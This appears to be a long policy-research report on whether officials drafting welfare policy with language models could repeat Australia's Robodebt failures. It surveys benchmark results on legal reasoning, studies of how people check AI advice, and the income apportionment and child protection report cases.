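| Claude Fable 5.1 | 74.9 | 83.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 70.6 | 86.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 68.2 | 78.1 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 67.1 | 57.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 65.3 | 79.6 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 63.2 | 54.7 |

Qwen 3.8 Max did slightly better than Gemini 3.8 Flash on food benefits but 22 points worse on Australian health rules, so a department would need results for its own area of law and the model its staff use. GovAI Chat, for example, includes Mistral models. Mistral Large answered 59.6 per cent of Epstein's questions correctly in July 2026, and Mistral Small answered 53.3 per cent correctly in September, although GovAI Chat may offer different versions from those tested.

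### Applying rules to facts and turning them into code

A tax return requires many connected steps, and an early mistake can make the final figure wrong. In July 2025 *TaxCalcBench* (2025) tested four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, on simplified US returns, and they calculated fewer than a third correctly. Columbia University's DAPLab research group has since tested nine models on tax filing. Claude Opus 5.5, released in 2026, came first, scoring 64.0 per cent on the group's ranking measure. The tests differ too much to show the exact rate of improvement. Claude Opus 5.5's errors were concentrated in a few areas, and its error rate on the deduction for medical and dental costs was more than five times its average.

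Exceptions to exceptions cause a different difficulty. For example, a law might require people to look for work unless they care for a child, but still require it if the child is over a certain age. In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) tested models on 225 cases involving rules of this kind, some from British immigration law and some from invented laws and insurance terms. In March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 correctly decided 61 of 68 cases under an invented law on certifying spacecraft. In all seven errors it rejected someone or something that qualified. Frontier models made no errors on 43 cases about English-language requirements, which could be met in several ways but had no deep chain of exceptions.

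Simpson and colleagues work for a company that sells a rival system, so they have an interest in finding such failures. But they published their cases and methods, which lets others check the results.

The best-documented attempt to turn benefit rules into code is an older set of four experiments, which Georgetown University researchers ran with models from 2024. The Digital Government Hub published them in March 2025 as *AI-Powered Rules as Code*. In the last experiment, the researchers gave GPT-4o an extract from Georgia's food-benefit manual and asked for a program that would decide whether an applicant had to register for work. They had checked that the extract contained everything the program needed.

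Given a short request, GPT-4o wrote a program that ran but gave incorrect results. With detailed instructions, the results were partly correct. When the researchers divided the work into stages, from a summary of the policy to an outline of the program and then the code, the finished program did not run. Current models write much better code than GPT-4o, so this experiment is weak evidence of what they would produce.

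Some developers use a language model only to translate the law into formal rules, which an ordinary program then applies to each case. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) proposes this for tax, and Simpson and colleagues sell such a system for eligibility decisions. The same facts then always produce the same answer, and a lawyer can inspect the rules before anyone uses them. However, if a rule is wrong, the program will still apply it consistently, as Robodebt's did.

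### Four ways advice can read well and still be wrong

The first is a fabricated source, such as the quotation that Deloitte's report attributed to the Amato orders. Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench*, a 2026 test of US tax research, provides indirect evidence of how well newer models handle sources. GLM 5.3 scored 81.3 per cent on finding the right rule or authority, while GPT 5.5 scored 44.2 per cent. This gap shows that a department's choice of model could make a large difference. However, the scores do not measure how often models fabricate sources, because a model can also lose marks by citing a real but irrelevant source or by missing the right one.

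A language model can also apply a real rule to the wrong question. The Georgetown researchers gave GPT-4o Georgia's food-benefit manual and asked who was eligible. Its answer listed criteria that included being aged 53 to 59, joining a work programme and already receiving food benefits. The model had apparently presented criteria for the work programme as the criteria for food benefits. A reader who didn't know the programme could have found these phrases in the manual and concluded that the answer was sound.

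A third problem is that models may accept a false premise in a request. Epstein included five immunisation questions on which the official guideline deliberately gives no instruction, so the correct answer was that there was none. In 82 per cent of cases the models gave an instruction anyway. That figure combines all 28 models, so it does not show whether the newest did better, and five questions are a small sample. But officials often build a premise into a request. If someone asks a model to explain how DHS will apply averaged income when a person does not reply, the model can explain this clearly and accurately without mentioning that DHS has no power to do it.

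The fourth way is to replace the legal test with something easier to measure or find, as Robodebt did with yearly income. The closest evidence is about models that used a familiar rule instead of the correct one. In *AI models are getting dramatically better at complex policy questions*, Guarino asked roughly 45 models how much a person could own and still qualify for food benefits. Older models gave the federal limit, although 37 states and Washington, DC, had dropped it for most people. In mid-2024, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet mentioned vaguely that some states had no limit. Later models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, gave much more useful answers.

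Guarino's results show clear progress on one question. Epstein found that the problem persisted in 2026 on a few questions about Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander health. Wrong answers gave the general population's rule, an outdated rule or another country's rule. None of these tests required a model to design a way to find overpayments from yearly data. An official who asked for that would already have suggested the proxy by offering only yearly data.

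### Repeated and reworded questions

Asking a model the same question several times can expose random errors, but not consistent ones. Simpson and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 ten more attempts at each of the seven spacecraft cases it had failed, and it got all 70 wrong. An official who saw ten matching answers might easily take them as confirmation.

Changing the instructions did not reliably help either. The researchers rewrote them so that the model would consider each exemption separately, the step it had been getting wrong. Wrongful rejections fell from seven to four, but the model also wrongly approved 20 cases, and its accuracy fell from 90 to 65 per cent.

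The Georgetown researchers had similar trouble. When they first asked GPT-4o to extract rules from benefit manuals, small changes in the wording of their requests altered the output so much that they wrote a fixed template for the model to fill in. With the same Georgia food-benefit manual, its answers to 19 differently worded requests scored between 3 and 13 out of 15. Some of those requests asked for different things, so wording alone does not explain the whole range.

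A company can also change a model without changing its name. When Simpson and colleagues repeated their tests in April 2026, most of the spacecraft errors had disappeared, although the developer had announced no new version. This change was an improvement, but the March results no longer applied to the model people were using in April. A department that relied on such a test would have to repeat it regularly.

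### Why official guidance is not a full cure

Epstein asked every question a second time with the relevant rule attached. Among the questions for which this comparison made sense, models failed at least one version 791 times. In 684 of these cases, or 86 per cent, the model was wrong from memory and right with the rule. Supplying the text was therefore the most effective remedy in any of these tests. In 81 cases the model was wrong both times, and in the other 26 it was right from memory but wrong with the rule.

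This result is close to the best a department could expect, because Epstein supplied the exact clause behind each answer. A working tool has to find that clause first, often in a manual of more than a thousand pages. When Columbia DAPLab gave GPT-6 Astra access to official tax documents, the model's score rose by only 7.3 percentage points.

The Georgetown researchers also found that supplying documents improved some parts of GPT-4o's answers much more than others. Without documents, it got none of the income and asset limits for food benefits right in the three states they tested. With documents, it filled in almost the whole template correctly. But when they asked for summaries and explanations, its answers scored above 4 out of 5 for accuracy in every state and never above 3.2 for completeness. An accurate brief can still mislead a minister if it omits the exception that makes a proposal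 unlawful.

One of the few errors in the template arose because the document collection lacked the relevant passage. GPT-4o entered a wrong value instead of reporting that the information was missing. Officials who attach a few documents to a request could easily cause the same error, because they may not know which section they have left out.

### Income apportionment

Official guidance may be wrong, and this is its most serious limit. Before December 2020, social security law generally required Centrelink to count wages in the fortnight in which a person earned them. Payslips often covered a different period and did not show which days the person had worked. Officers therefore spread the wages evenly over the payslip period, even when it crossed from one Centrelink fortnight into the next, a practice called income apportionment.

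*Lessons in lawfulness* (Anderson, 2023) illustrates apportionment with a casual worker whose payslip showed A$1,400 for 14 days, half of them in one Centrelink fortnight and half in the next. The worker had earned $1,120 in the first fortnight and $280 in the second, but apportionment put $700 in each. This overstated income in the second fortnight, which could reduce that fortnight's benefit.

Anderson, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, found that the practice had been unlawful since at least 2003, except where people worked regular hours for regular pay. Officials had misread section 1073B of the Social Security Act, which allowed them to spread income over the days within a Centrelink fortnight but not across fortnights.

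Apportionment resembled Robodebt's averaging but used a shorter period, usually between a week and a month. Anderson stressed that the agencies knew from the start that Robodebt needed a change in the law, whereas they sincerely believed that the Act permitted apportionment. Their belief did not make the practice lawful, and it may have made the error harder to find because nobody had a reason to look for it.

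Income apportionment may have affected about 5.5 million debts, worth $4.4 billion and held by around 3 million people, according to the Office of Impact Analysis' *Resolution Approach for Income Apportionment* (2025). The Senate Community Affairs Legislation Committee (2025) reported that Services Australia had used apportionment in about 63 per cent of the employment-income debts it sampled. As with Robodebt, the errors went in both directions, and in roughly 35 to 40 per cent of sampled cases the debt would have been slightly higher without apportionment.

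The agencies became aware of the problem after a senator asked about it in October 2020 and a tribunal sent two debts back for recalculation in February 2021. Their lawyers then disagreed about how to calculate the old debts. In December 2023, Anderson's *Accountability in Action* found that the agencies had not done enough to fix the problem. The Full Federal Court accepted DSS's preferred method for recalculating debts in July 2025, in a case brought by Matthew Chaplin.

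In December 2025, Parliament then passed an Act that retrospectively made apportionment valid for income earned between 1 July 1991 and 6 December 2020, and set up a scheme to make payments to people affected. The Office of Impact Analysis had warned that recalculating the debts would occupy thousands of officials for years. The Act expressly excludes Robodebt's averaging of tax-office income. The Parliament of Australia's *Bills Digest No. 45, 2025-26* describes the apportionment law as part of a series of responses to unlawful decisions by agencies, most of which had not realised they were breaking the law.

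If officials in 2015 had given a language model only the agencies' guidance and past decisions, it would probably have recommended apportionment. This assumes the guidance reflected what officers did, which is likely because the misreading was so widespread. The model might have found the error if officials had also supplied section 1073B and asked whether the practice complied with it. Asking a model whether a policy complies with the legislation is more likely to expose such an error than asking it how to follow the policy.

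Since December 2025, a model that relied on memory could wrongly treat debts calculated by income apportionment as invalid. The Ombudsman's 2023 reports describe the method as unlawful, but according to the Department of Social Services' *4.5.1 Validation of the historical use of income apportionment*, these debts are now valid and enforceable. Checking the current official guide would correct this mistake.

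### Tests closer to policy design

Designing a measure also involves predicting how people will respond to it. In September 2026, *Can Large Language Models Anticipate Behavioral Responses to Social Policies?* compared how well 18 models predicted pension enrolment among China's flexible workers, who lack regular employment. A model trained for this task scored 0.93, where 1 is perfect. Claude Opus 4.6 scored slightly higher, but the difference was too small to show which was better.

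This ability could be useful in welfare policy, since Robodebt's results depended heavily on how many people answered its letters. But a good forecast of the response rate would not have shown whether DHS could lawfully raise debts against those people. It might even have made the expected savings look more reliable.

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports* (Abdurahaman, Puri and colleagues, 2026) reports another relevant test and suggests that later ones cover claims that draw on several documents. This would matter in a case like Robodebt, where the brief that Morrison signed and the later proposal contradicted each other on the need for legislation. A model could summarise each document correctly and still miss the contradiction. Neither of these two tests compares a model's policy recommendations with those of experts.

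### How to test for a flaw like Robodebt's

Asking a model whether the government can raise a welfare debt by averaging a person's yearly income would mostly test its memory, because models are trained on a great deal of writing about Robodebt, including the Royal Commission's report. A fair test has to put the same flaw in a scheme the model has never encountered.

Suppose a law gives households a rebate for each month in which they use less than 10,000 litres of water. Water companies report only yearly totals. A department proposes to divide each total by 12 and reclaim the rebates of any household whose average exceeds the limit, unless the household can produce its old meter readings. One household used 6,000 litres a month for half the year and 18,000 for the other half, and correctly received six rebates. Its average is 12,000 litres, so the department would reclaim all six.

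The model would receive the law, the proposal and the costing. One version of the proposal would describe the averaging, as the DHS brief of January 2015 did. A harder version would leave it out, as the New Policy Proposal of March 2015 did, so the model would have to infer from the costing that the department could not afford to check so many households individually.

The wording of the request should also vary:

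- "Does this proposal comply with the law?"
- "Write a brief recommending this proposal to the minister."
- "Shorten this proposal. Our lawyers have confirmed that it needs no legislation."

The first request points towards the flaw. The other two test whether the model raises a legal problem without being asked, and the third also includes a false assurance like the one in Robodebt's checklist. Researchers would need to repeat each request and record the date and the model's version. They would also need similar proposals without the flaw, such as one based on monthly meter readings, because otherwise a model that objected to every proposal would get a perfect score.

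Policy lawyers should receive the same papers and a realistic deadline, perhaps two days. The markers should not know which answers came from people. To pass, an answer would have to explain that a yearly total cannot show how much water a household used in a particular month. A general warning about legal risk would not pass, because it would be too easy to ignore. People can find this kind of flaw, as a DSS policy adviser did in November 2014.

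If the model also writes code for the scheme, researchers should check the results against evidence that the scheme itself did not produce. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) did this for rules a computer had derived from Korean law. In the water example, the evidence would be the real monthly readings. Researchers could also move water use from one month to another without changing the yearly total. This should sometimes change the number of rebates a household is entitled to, but a program based on averages would always give the same answer.

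Epstein kept 112 of the 142 health questions private so that developers could not train models on them, and a test of this kind would need the same protection.

None of the studies above is such a test, though a government or an AI company may have run one privately. The closest is *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (2026), which asked models to check strategies for reducing US tax, complete partial ones and invent new ones. One model found a strategy that appeared to be new. This suggests models can work out consequences of a law that specialists have missed, at least when asked to.

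## Do officials check the advice that a model gives them?

People who use AI at work catch some of its errors and miss others, including some they would not have made on their own. They also reject a lot of correct advice. The best evidence comes from people doing related work, such as caseworkers, central bank staff and doctors. None of the experiments below tested whether policy officials notice a legal flaw in a model's draft of a welfare measure.

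### When accepting advice is a mistake

Relying on advice is sensible if the adviser is usually right and checking would be more trouble than the occasional error. Officials who use a model to find the right chapter of a manual risk little by trusting it, because they will soon notice if it is the wrong chapter.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than it needs. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI systems that look for software flaws, says this bias can lead people to act on wrong advice or to overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it. The second error may be harder to avoid in policy work, because an official who receives a list of five legal risks may not think of others.

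Selective acceptance means adopting advice that suits what one already believes or wants and questioning the rest. An official under pressure to find savings might accept a model's advice that a measure needs no legislation, but seek a second opinion on advice that it does.

Either tendency could lead someone to accept wrong advice. Researchers can tell the two apart by giving the same wrong advice to people who would welcome it and people who would not. If both groups accept it, automation bias is the more likely cause.

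### Experiments with Dutch civil servants

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, who study public administration, tested for both tendencies in the Netherlands before ChatGPT appeared. They gave participants a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence, and told some that an algorithm had made it and others that a human expert had. If people trusted machines too much, those told it came from an algorithm would have followed it more often. The researchers did not find this in either the first experiment, with 605 people, or the second, with 904.

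The second experiment also varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. This selective acceptance was no stronger for the algorithm's advice than for the expert's.

Those participants were members of the public. When Alon-Barkat and Busuioc repeated the experiment with 1,345 civil servants, they found neither tendency. The repeat came shortly after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, partly because they relied on an algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggested that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, the result may not hold at other times or in other countries.

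A prediction about a teacher also contains no argument to read. Newer studies of language models examine situations closer to that of an official with a draft brief.

### Caseworkers with a chatbot

In *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026), 125 caseworkers from non-profits in Los Angeles answered 45 difficult questions about US food benefits. These caseworkers help people apply but do not decide claims or make policy. A control group of 31 worked alone, while the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers prepared the suggestions in advance so they could vary the share that was correct from 53 to 100 per cent.

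Caseworkers working alone answered 49 per cent of the questions correctly, while those given chatbot suggestions averaged about 70 per cent. Even the group with the least accurate chatbots, which were right 53 to 73 per cent of the time, reached 57 per cent. But on the questions that caseworkers working alone found easiest, a wrong suggestion reduced accuracy by two-thirds, evidently because many caseworkers gave up an answer they would have got right.

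Caseworkers also ignored good advice. On the hardest questions, those who saw only correct suggestions scored 65 per cent, compared with 22 per cent for the control group, but they could have scored 100 per cent by copying the suggestions. Gosciak and colleagues call this levelling-off the "AI underreliance plateau". The caseworkers accepted bad suggestions and rejected good ones, which suggests that they often could not tell them apart. Telling them to be more sceptical would have prevented some errors and caused others.

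The researchers asked participants not to look anything up, so the trial shows how well people judge advice from their own knowledge, although at work they could open the manual. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* describes the same trial and a 14-week pilot in real work, where chatbot use tended to decline over time. The company that built the chatbot helped run the evaluation. Its summary, *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers* (Chen, Esposito and colleagues), reports that the chatbot particularly helped newer staff, who are probably also the least able to spot a wrong answer.

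### Staff at a central bank

*Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) is the study closest to policy work. At the Central Bank of Ireland, 143 staff chose either a document task or a data task, and some of them, selected at random, then received a tool based on GPT-4o.

In the document task, staff answered questions about an insurance company's published report. Those with the tool took 33 minutes on average instead of 50, and graders rated their answers 17 per cent higher. The wording of the questions may explain part of the gain in quality, since many people without the tool answered only "yes" or "no" to two of them and lost marks for lack of detail. The tool helped most when the answer was in one section of the report. Its users did worse on questions that required them to combine information from throughout the document. An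 official has to do the same to see that a proposal's savings contradict its description.

On the data task, staff with the tool scored 32.3 out of 40 and those without it scored 36.5. Because staff were assigned to the groups at random, the gap suggests that people submitted wrong answers they would have got right without the tool. Many participants in this task had technical or data jobs, so expertise did not fully prevent these errors.

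In a survey afterwards, a third of the respondents who had used the tool said they had taken its output directly as their final answer, and half said they had combined it with their own knowledge. Only 51 people replied, including some who had not used the tool. Several participants also described checking answers against the report, although some were unsure whether to trust the tool's answers.

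### Doctors and other experts

Doctors have taken part in more trials than officials have. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three in which doctors used a language model. In 2024 access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well alone. In 2025 doctors with GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care but took longer. In 2026 a model improved diagnosis whether it gave the first or second opinion. Adding a doctor did not reliably improve on the model's results alone in any of the three trials.

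Wrong advice can also mislead specialists. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged tissue samples, first alone and then with an AI system's estimate. Across 560 assessments, they changed their answer to the main question 67 times to agree with the AI. Of these changes, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one. Those 38 were about 7 per cent of all assessments, but the share must have been higher among cases where the AI was wrong, because the total includes cases where it was right.

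Automation bias seems to be weaker among experts than among the general public. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. The four without it all used experts on tasks that fitted their jobs. Many of the others used paid online workers, who didn't know the subject and had little reason to check carefully.

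This is encouraging when a social security lawyer reviews a paragraph on the income test, but less so when the same lawyer reads the costing or when compliance staff write about law they do not understand. A New Policy Proposal covers too many subjects for one reader to be an expert in all of them.

### Do people accept only what suits them?

Language models tend to agree with their users, so they might reinforce what an official already wants to do. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested this in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* with 1,500 participants, who were not policy staff. The study covered 30 kinds of decision, including support for public policies. Participants first recorded which way they were leaning. Some then discussed the decision with a chatbot before making a final choice.

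The chatbot offered 63 per cent more arguments for a participant's initial view than against it. On average, it still drew people away from that view, and the choices of opposing groups moved closer together by 0.22 standard deviations. Accuracy improved slightly on questions with a correct answer. When the researchers instructed the chatbot to be more flattering and agreeable, it moderated people's views less, but the conversations still did not make people significantly more extreme than having no chat. Conlon and Schwardmann had surveyed 249 researchers beforehand, and 82 per cent expected the chatbot to push people further apart.

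Other evidence also suggests that people don't take only the advice they like. According to *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026), a 2024 study by Fisher and colleagues found that people who talked to a politically biased model shifted their decisions on public spending towards its bias, whatever their own politics. They were largely unaware of it. If officials respond in the same way, a model's bias could affect their briefs even when they disagree with it.

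Neither experiment reproduced the pressures inside a department. The participants made their own choices and had no manager who had already promised the savings. An official can also ask a model to write the case for a decision already made, and the model may then offer no counterargument. Selective acceptance therefore remains a plausible risk in policy work, but these experiments give no reason to assume that models generally cause it.

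### What makes a check work

Showing a reviewer the model's reasoning does not reliably help. *AI Consilium* describes an experiment in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. In another, written explanations made doctors more likely to agree with a diagnosis even though the explanations contained errors. *Trusting the Tool* suggests that explanations do reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task from scratch.

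A model's draft might state that a proposal is "consistent with the Act" and add three paragraphs of reasoning. A lawyer has to redo most of the legal analysis to check that reasoning. If the draft quotes the section on fortnightly income and links to it, the lawyer can open the Act and compare the words in a minute. That would expose a fabricated quotation but would not reveal a relevant section that the draft left out.

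A muddled paragraph from a colleague often shows that the colleague did not understand the subject. Readers lose this sign when a model writes well. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) notes that models use a consistent voice across many fields, so people who have no way of their own to check a field have little means of judging the advice. Research cited in *Trusting the Tool* found that people given fluent help felt strongly that they understood the material but learned the least.

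The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants reviewed data labels suggested by an AI system. They corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra work, and when they had a more favourable view of AI. An official who rejects a model's paragraph may have to find the law, write a replacement and explain the delay, while accepting it takes no work.

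Disagreement can also have personal consequences. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) summarises earlier research which found that people relied less on automated advice when they had to account for their decisions to others. The effect on a policy official would depend on who they answered to. An official who must defend a brief before a court has a reason to look for flaws, but one who answers to a manager like Golightly, whose staff were afraid to bring her bad news, has a reason not to look.

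*Trusting the Tool* reports that people over-rely on a machine's advice less when they form their own view before seeing it. A reviewer could, for example, write down what the law requires before opening the draft. But getting people to think harder is not always so effective. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) compared several ways of doing this in AI-assisted writing, and only some of the differences in how often people missed errors were statistically significant. All of these methods also take time.

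### Twice as many briefs

If a model speeds up drafting, reviewers may have more to read. In the Irish document task, the time saved would let staff answer about 50% more questions in the same hours. Boughey (2026), in *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, reports that language models have already greatly increased the workload of many courts, tribunals and complaints bodies. There is no comparable figure for policy briefs, so the following example uses invented numbers.

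Suppose a team has 80 hours a week to review 20 briefs, or four hours for each. A model doubles the number of briefs to 40, and the team gets no more staff:

time per brief = 80 ÷ 40 = 2 hours

Suppose also that one brief in ten contains a serious legal flaw, and that reviewers find 80 per cent of these flaws when they spend four hours on each brief but only 40 per cent when they spend two. Over ten weeks, the original 200 briefs would contain 20 flaws, and reviewers would miss 4. The 400 briefs written with the model would contain 40 flaws, and reviewers would miss 24, six times as many.

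A better model could offset this. If reviewers still had only two hours per brief, the share of flawed briefs would have to fall from one in ten to about one in 60 for the number of missed flaws to return to 4. The department could also limit the number of briefs, hire reviewers, or use a model to speed up the checking. A team might do better to spend four hours on each of the 20 riskiest briefs and none on the rest, instead of two hours on every brief, but only if it can tell which ones are risky.

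In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure did not change how often experts abandoned a correct judgement, but it made the resulting errors larger. The assumption that halving the time available halves accuracy may therefore be too pessimistic for some kinds of work, though it may be too optimistic for others, such as a legal question that takes three hours to research.

### A report to the Children's Court

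In 2023 a child protection worker in the Australian state of Victoria used ChatGPT to help write a report for the Children's Court on whether a young child needed protection. The parents faced charges over sexual offences that did not involve the child.

*Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024), by Victoria's information commissioner (OVIC), found that the worker's report played down the risk to a child. One part of the report described how the father had used a child's doll for sexual purposes, but another listed the same doll among the "age-appropriate toys" the parents had provided and treated it as a strength.

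The worker claimed to have checked and edited ChatGPT's output. The team manager then reviewed and approved the report, and it went to the court. A lawyer at the department read it about a week later, on the day of another hearing, and noticed the strange language and the poor risk assessment. The department withdrew the report and supplied a new one. OVIC found that the errors had not changed any decision about the child.

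The worker and the manager could have found the mistake without an outside source, because the document contained two contradictory descriptions of the doll. The mistake got through the formal sign-off. The lawyer found it on a fresh reading, but only after the court had received the report.

The department then reviewed 796 cases that the worker's unit had handled over a year, and found signs of possible ChatGPT use in 100. The unit's work had wider problems, and reviewers often could not tell whether ChatGPT or a person had written a bad passage. They found no other case where ChatGPT use could have had the same effect on the assessment of risk. iTnews' *Vic case worker used ChatGPT to draft child protection report* reported that the department called the incident "isolated". However, the department could not see what staff typed into ChatGPT. Nearly 900 employees had visited the site in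 the second half of 2023, and when the department asked them for examples of how they used such tools, ten replied.

Errors are easier to find in a court report than in policy advice. A court report concerns one family, and a reviewer can check it against the facts in that family's file. The parents can dispute it, and a judge will soon examine it. A confidential policy proposal gets no such outside scrutiny. More officials see it before anyone acts on it, but that helps only if each of them checks it instead of assuming that someone else has.

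### Worse than a colleague or a consultant?

Officials accepted advice without checking it long before they had language models. In 2015 ministers relied on summaries of Robodebt, and ten years later DEWR missed the false references in Deloitte's report. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found that people followed a human expert's prediction about as readily as an algorithm's. Checking may therefore be poor whether a person or a model writes the draft. It would be unfair to compare a model with an ideal official who reads every source.

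Whether officials are worse off for accepting a model's advice unchecked depends on what the model replaces. The chatbot on which the Los Angeles trial was based answered 85 per cent of the researchers' questions correctly, far more than caseworkers did alone. An official with no legal training and no access to a lawyer might do better to accept such a model's answer unchecked than to guess. But a department that replaced the DSS adviser who correctly identified the problem with averaging in November 2014 would need a very good model to get advice of the same quality.

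Colleagues and consultants offer some protections that a model lacks. They can lose their reputation or their fee, they can write only so many briefs a week, and their mistakes vary from person to person. If a whole department uses one model, the same misreading of the law can appear in many briefs, and asking the model again may not expose it. *Administrative decision making with generative AI* (2026) proposes that agencies adopt a formal procedure for verifying a model's output. The procedure would need an independent source, such as the Act or a lawyer who has not seen the draft.

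Researchers could test whether officials check a model's advice as carefully as a person's by giving them all the same flawed brief and telling some that a colleague wrote it, some that a consultant did and others that a model did. If each group found the flaw equally often, that would suggest that the supposed author doesn't affect how well officials check. To test the effect of volume, another group would need to review twice as many briefs in the same time.

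## Which of Robodebt's failures would carry over to model-drafted policy?

Officials using a language model could repeat most of the mistakes that got Robodebt through Cabinet, and some would be easier to make with the model. The failures that hurt recipients directly, such as making people disprove a debt, would return only if the government adopted and implemented a policy that contained them.

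### The argument from precedent

Critics of AI in government often cite Robodebt as a warning. Electronic Frontiers Australia, a digital rights group, argues that if an AI tool forms part of government decision-making "in any way", the government could face legal actions like those over Robodebt. According to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, the Royal Commission thought that future programs using more sophisticated AI could do even more damage, because they would work faster and on a larger scale, and what went wrong would be harder to trace.

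Applied to policy drafting, the argument runs as follows:

1. Robodebt caused harm because it had certain features, such as a rule that did not match the law and savings that nobody had properly tested.
2. Policy drafted with a language model shares those features.
3. Model-drafted policy therefore risks the same kind of harm.

The first premise is disputed, because people who have studied Robodebt disagree about which features caused the harm. The second is true of some features and false of others. Even if both premises hold, the conclusion does not show that models make policy worse, because people produced Robodebt without language models. Any rushed proposal can contain an untested costing, so this is a reason to worry about models only if they make untested costings more common or harder to notice.

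The warning from Electronic Frontiers Australia also applies better to some uses of AI than others. In Amato's case, the court dealt with a debt, not the brief Morrison had signed. Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making* gives a Senate committee's definition, which covers software that recommends an administrative decision or guides an official through the relevant law. This includes a model that helps an official decide one person's claim, but not one that drafts a New Policy Proposal, because Cabinet is not deciding anyone's case.

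### Was Robodebt a failure of automation?

Donald Moynihan, who teaches public policy, argues in *Robodebt: When automation fails* that Robodebt was a case of automation, which he defines as "the use of data to create digital defaults for decisions". Robodebt's default was that people who did not respond owed the money. Some who did respond accepted a debt without realising it, by clicking "Next" at the end of a long web page. The University of Queensland's *How to avoid algorithmic decision-making mistakes* adds that the Department of Human Services (DHS) moved the job of checking the computer's calculations from its staff to the public.

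The Royal Commission gave this view some support. It called the removal of human intervention "a key factor in the harm" the scheme did, according to the technology publication Information Age. If automation was the main problem, better-designed automation should have prevented the harm. UNSW Allens Hub (2023) argued this in its submission to the inquiry and set out criteria for trustworthy automated systems.

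Others think the computer was incidental. Anton van den Hengel, an AI researcher in Adelaide, wrote that "the problem with Robodebt was the policy, not the technology", in an email quoted in *A failure of artificial intelligence* (Graycar and Masters, 2021). Terry Carney, the welfare law academic, took a similar position in *The Automated Welfare State* (2023). He noted that earlier automation had protected Centrelink from serious errors as it lost experienced staff, and attributed the trouble to a rush to put services online and to failures of governance, design, ethics and legality.

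*Ten lessons for public servants from Robodebt* (Mulgan, 2024) puts most of the blame for the scheme's illegality on senior public servants. The heads of in-house legal divisions did not pass on their staff's doubts, and departmental leaders did not press for independent expert advice.

Peter Whiteford went further in 2021, calling the scheme intentional rather than the result of design mistakes, in a passage that Graycar and Masters quote. Graycar and Masters saw no evidence of evil intent at the outset. The later inquiries support a view between these two. DHS chose averaging deliberately and Withnell deceived DSS about it, but Ryman and Britton honestly believed averaging was lawful.

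Jacob Priergaard's research helps explain why DHS was looking for such a scheme. According to Australian National University's *How rebuilt institutions can prevent another Robodebt*, governments had introduced new welfare compliance measures almost every year for decades. The budget process required each agency to find savings, and because DHS only delivered services, it could find them only by becoming more efficient or enforcing the rules more strictly. Automating the whole process, from calculation to debt notice, was new.

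The 2015 pilot is the best evidence on this dispute. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that the pilot was meant to have staff apply averaging by hand to people who did not respond, because programmers had not finished the automated system. DHS could therefore produce false debts without automation, but not nearly as many. The Australian Academy of the Humanities similarly argues that staff could have made the same miscalculations, but more slowly and perhaps with more room for people to challenge them.

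The averaging rule produced false debts, and automation made it affordable to raise them in bulk. The savings that Cabinet approved depended on that automation.

Van den Hengel blamed the policy to defend AI. But Robodebt is a closer precedent for model-drafted policy if bad advice and misconduct caused it than if automation did, because officials now use models to prepare advice. If automation was the cause, the better comparison is with AI systems that decide claims. In RMIT's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down*, Nataliya Ilyushina blamed people's poor judgement of what the machine could do. That explanation applies to both uses of AI, since an official relying on a model's draft can also make that mistake.

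### Nine failures compared

| Failure in Robodebt | In model-drafted policy |
|---|---|
| A proxy replaced the legal test | Carries over |
| Officials mistook past practice for law | Carries over, but can reverse if officials give the model the Act |
| Wording hid the legal problem | Carries over and becomes easier |
| Staff did not properly consult lawyers | Carries over and may get worse |
| Nobody properly tested the savings assumptions | Carries over |
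| Recipients had to disprove their debts | Returns only if the policy requires it |
| One error reached hundreds of thousands of people | Disappears at the drafting stage, but returns if a system applies the rule |
| Officials ignored warnings | Carries over; warnings are easier to get and easier to delete |
| Responsibility was unclear | Gets worse unless departments keep good records |

### Mistakes in the advice

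DHS used yearly income because it had that data. An official who asks a model to find savings in tax records steers it towards the same proxy. The model's draft might include an objection, but most of the options it lists will probably use yearly data.

Mulgan describes senior officials promoting a "suspect narrative that the Scheme was based on longstanding lawful practice". The income apportionment case suggests that a model given only a department's manuals and old briefs would probably repeat such a narrative, while one also given the Act might reveal the error.

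Withnell hid averaging from DSS by deliberately removing it from the proposal and putting a false statement in its place. A model can leave out the same information without anyone intending it, for example when an official asks it to cut a brief to one page. Long answers can also obscure a problem. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reports that the Open Data Institute found chatbots often buried key facts in their answers, though the models tested included small and older ones.

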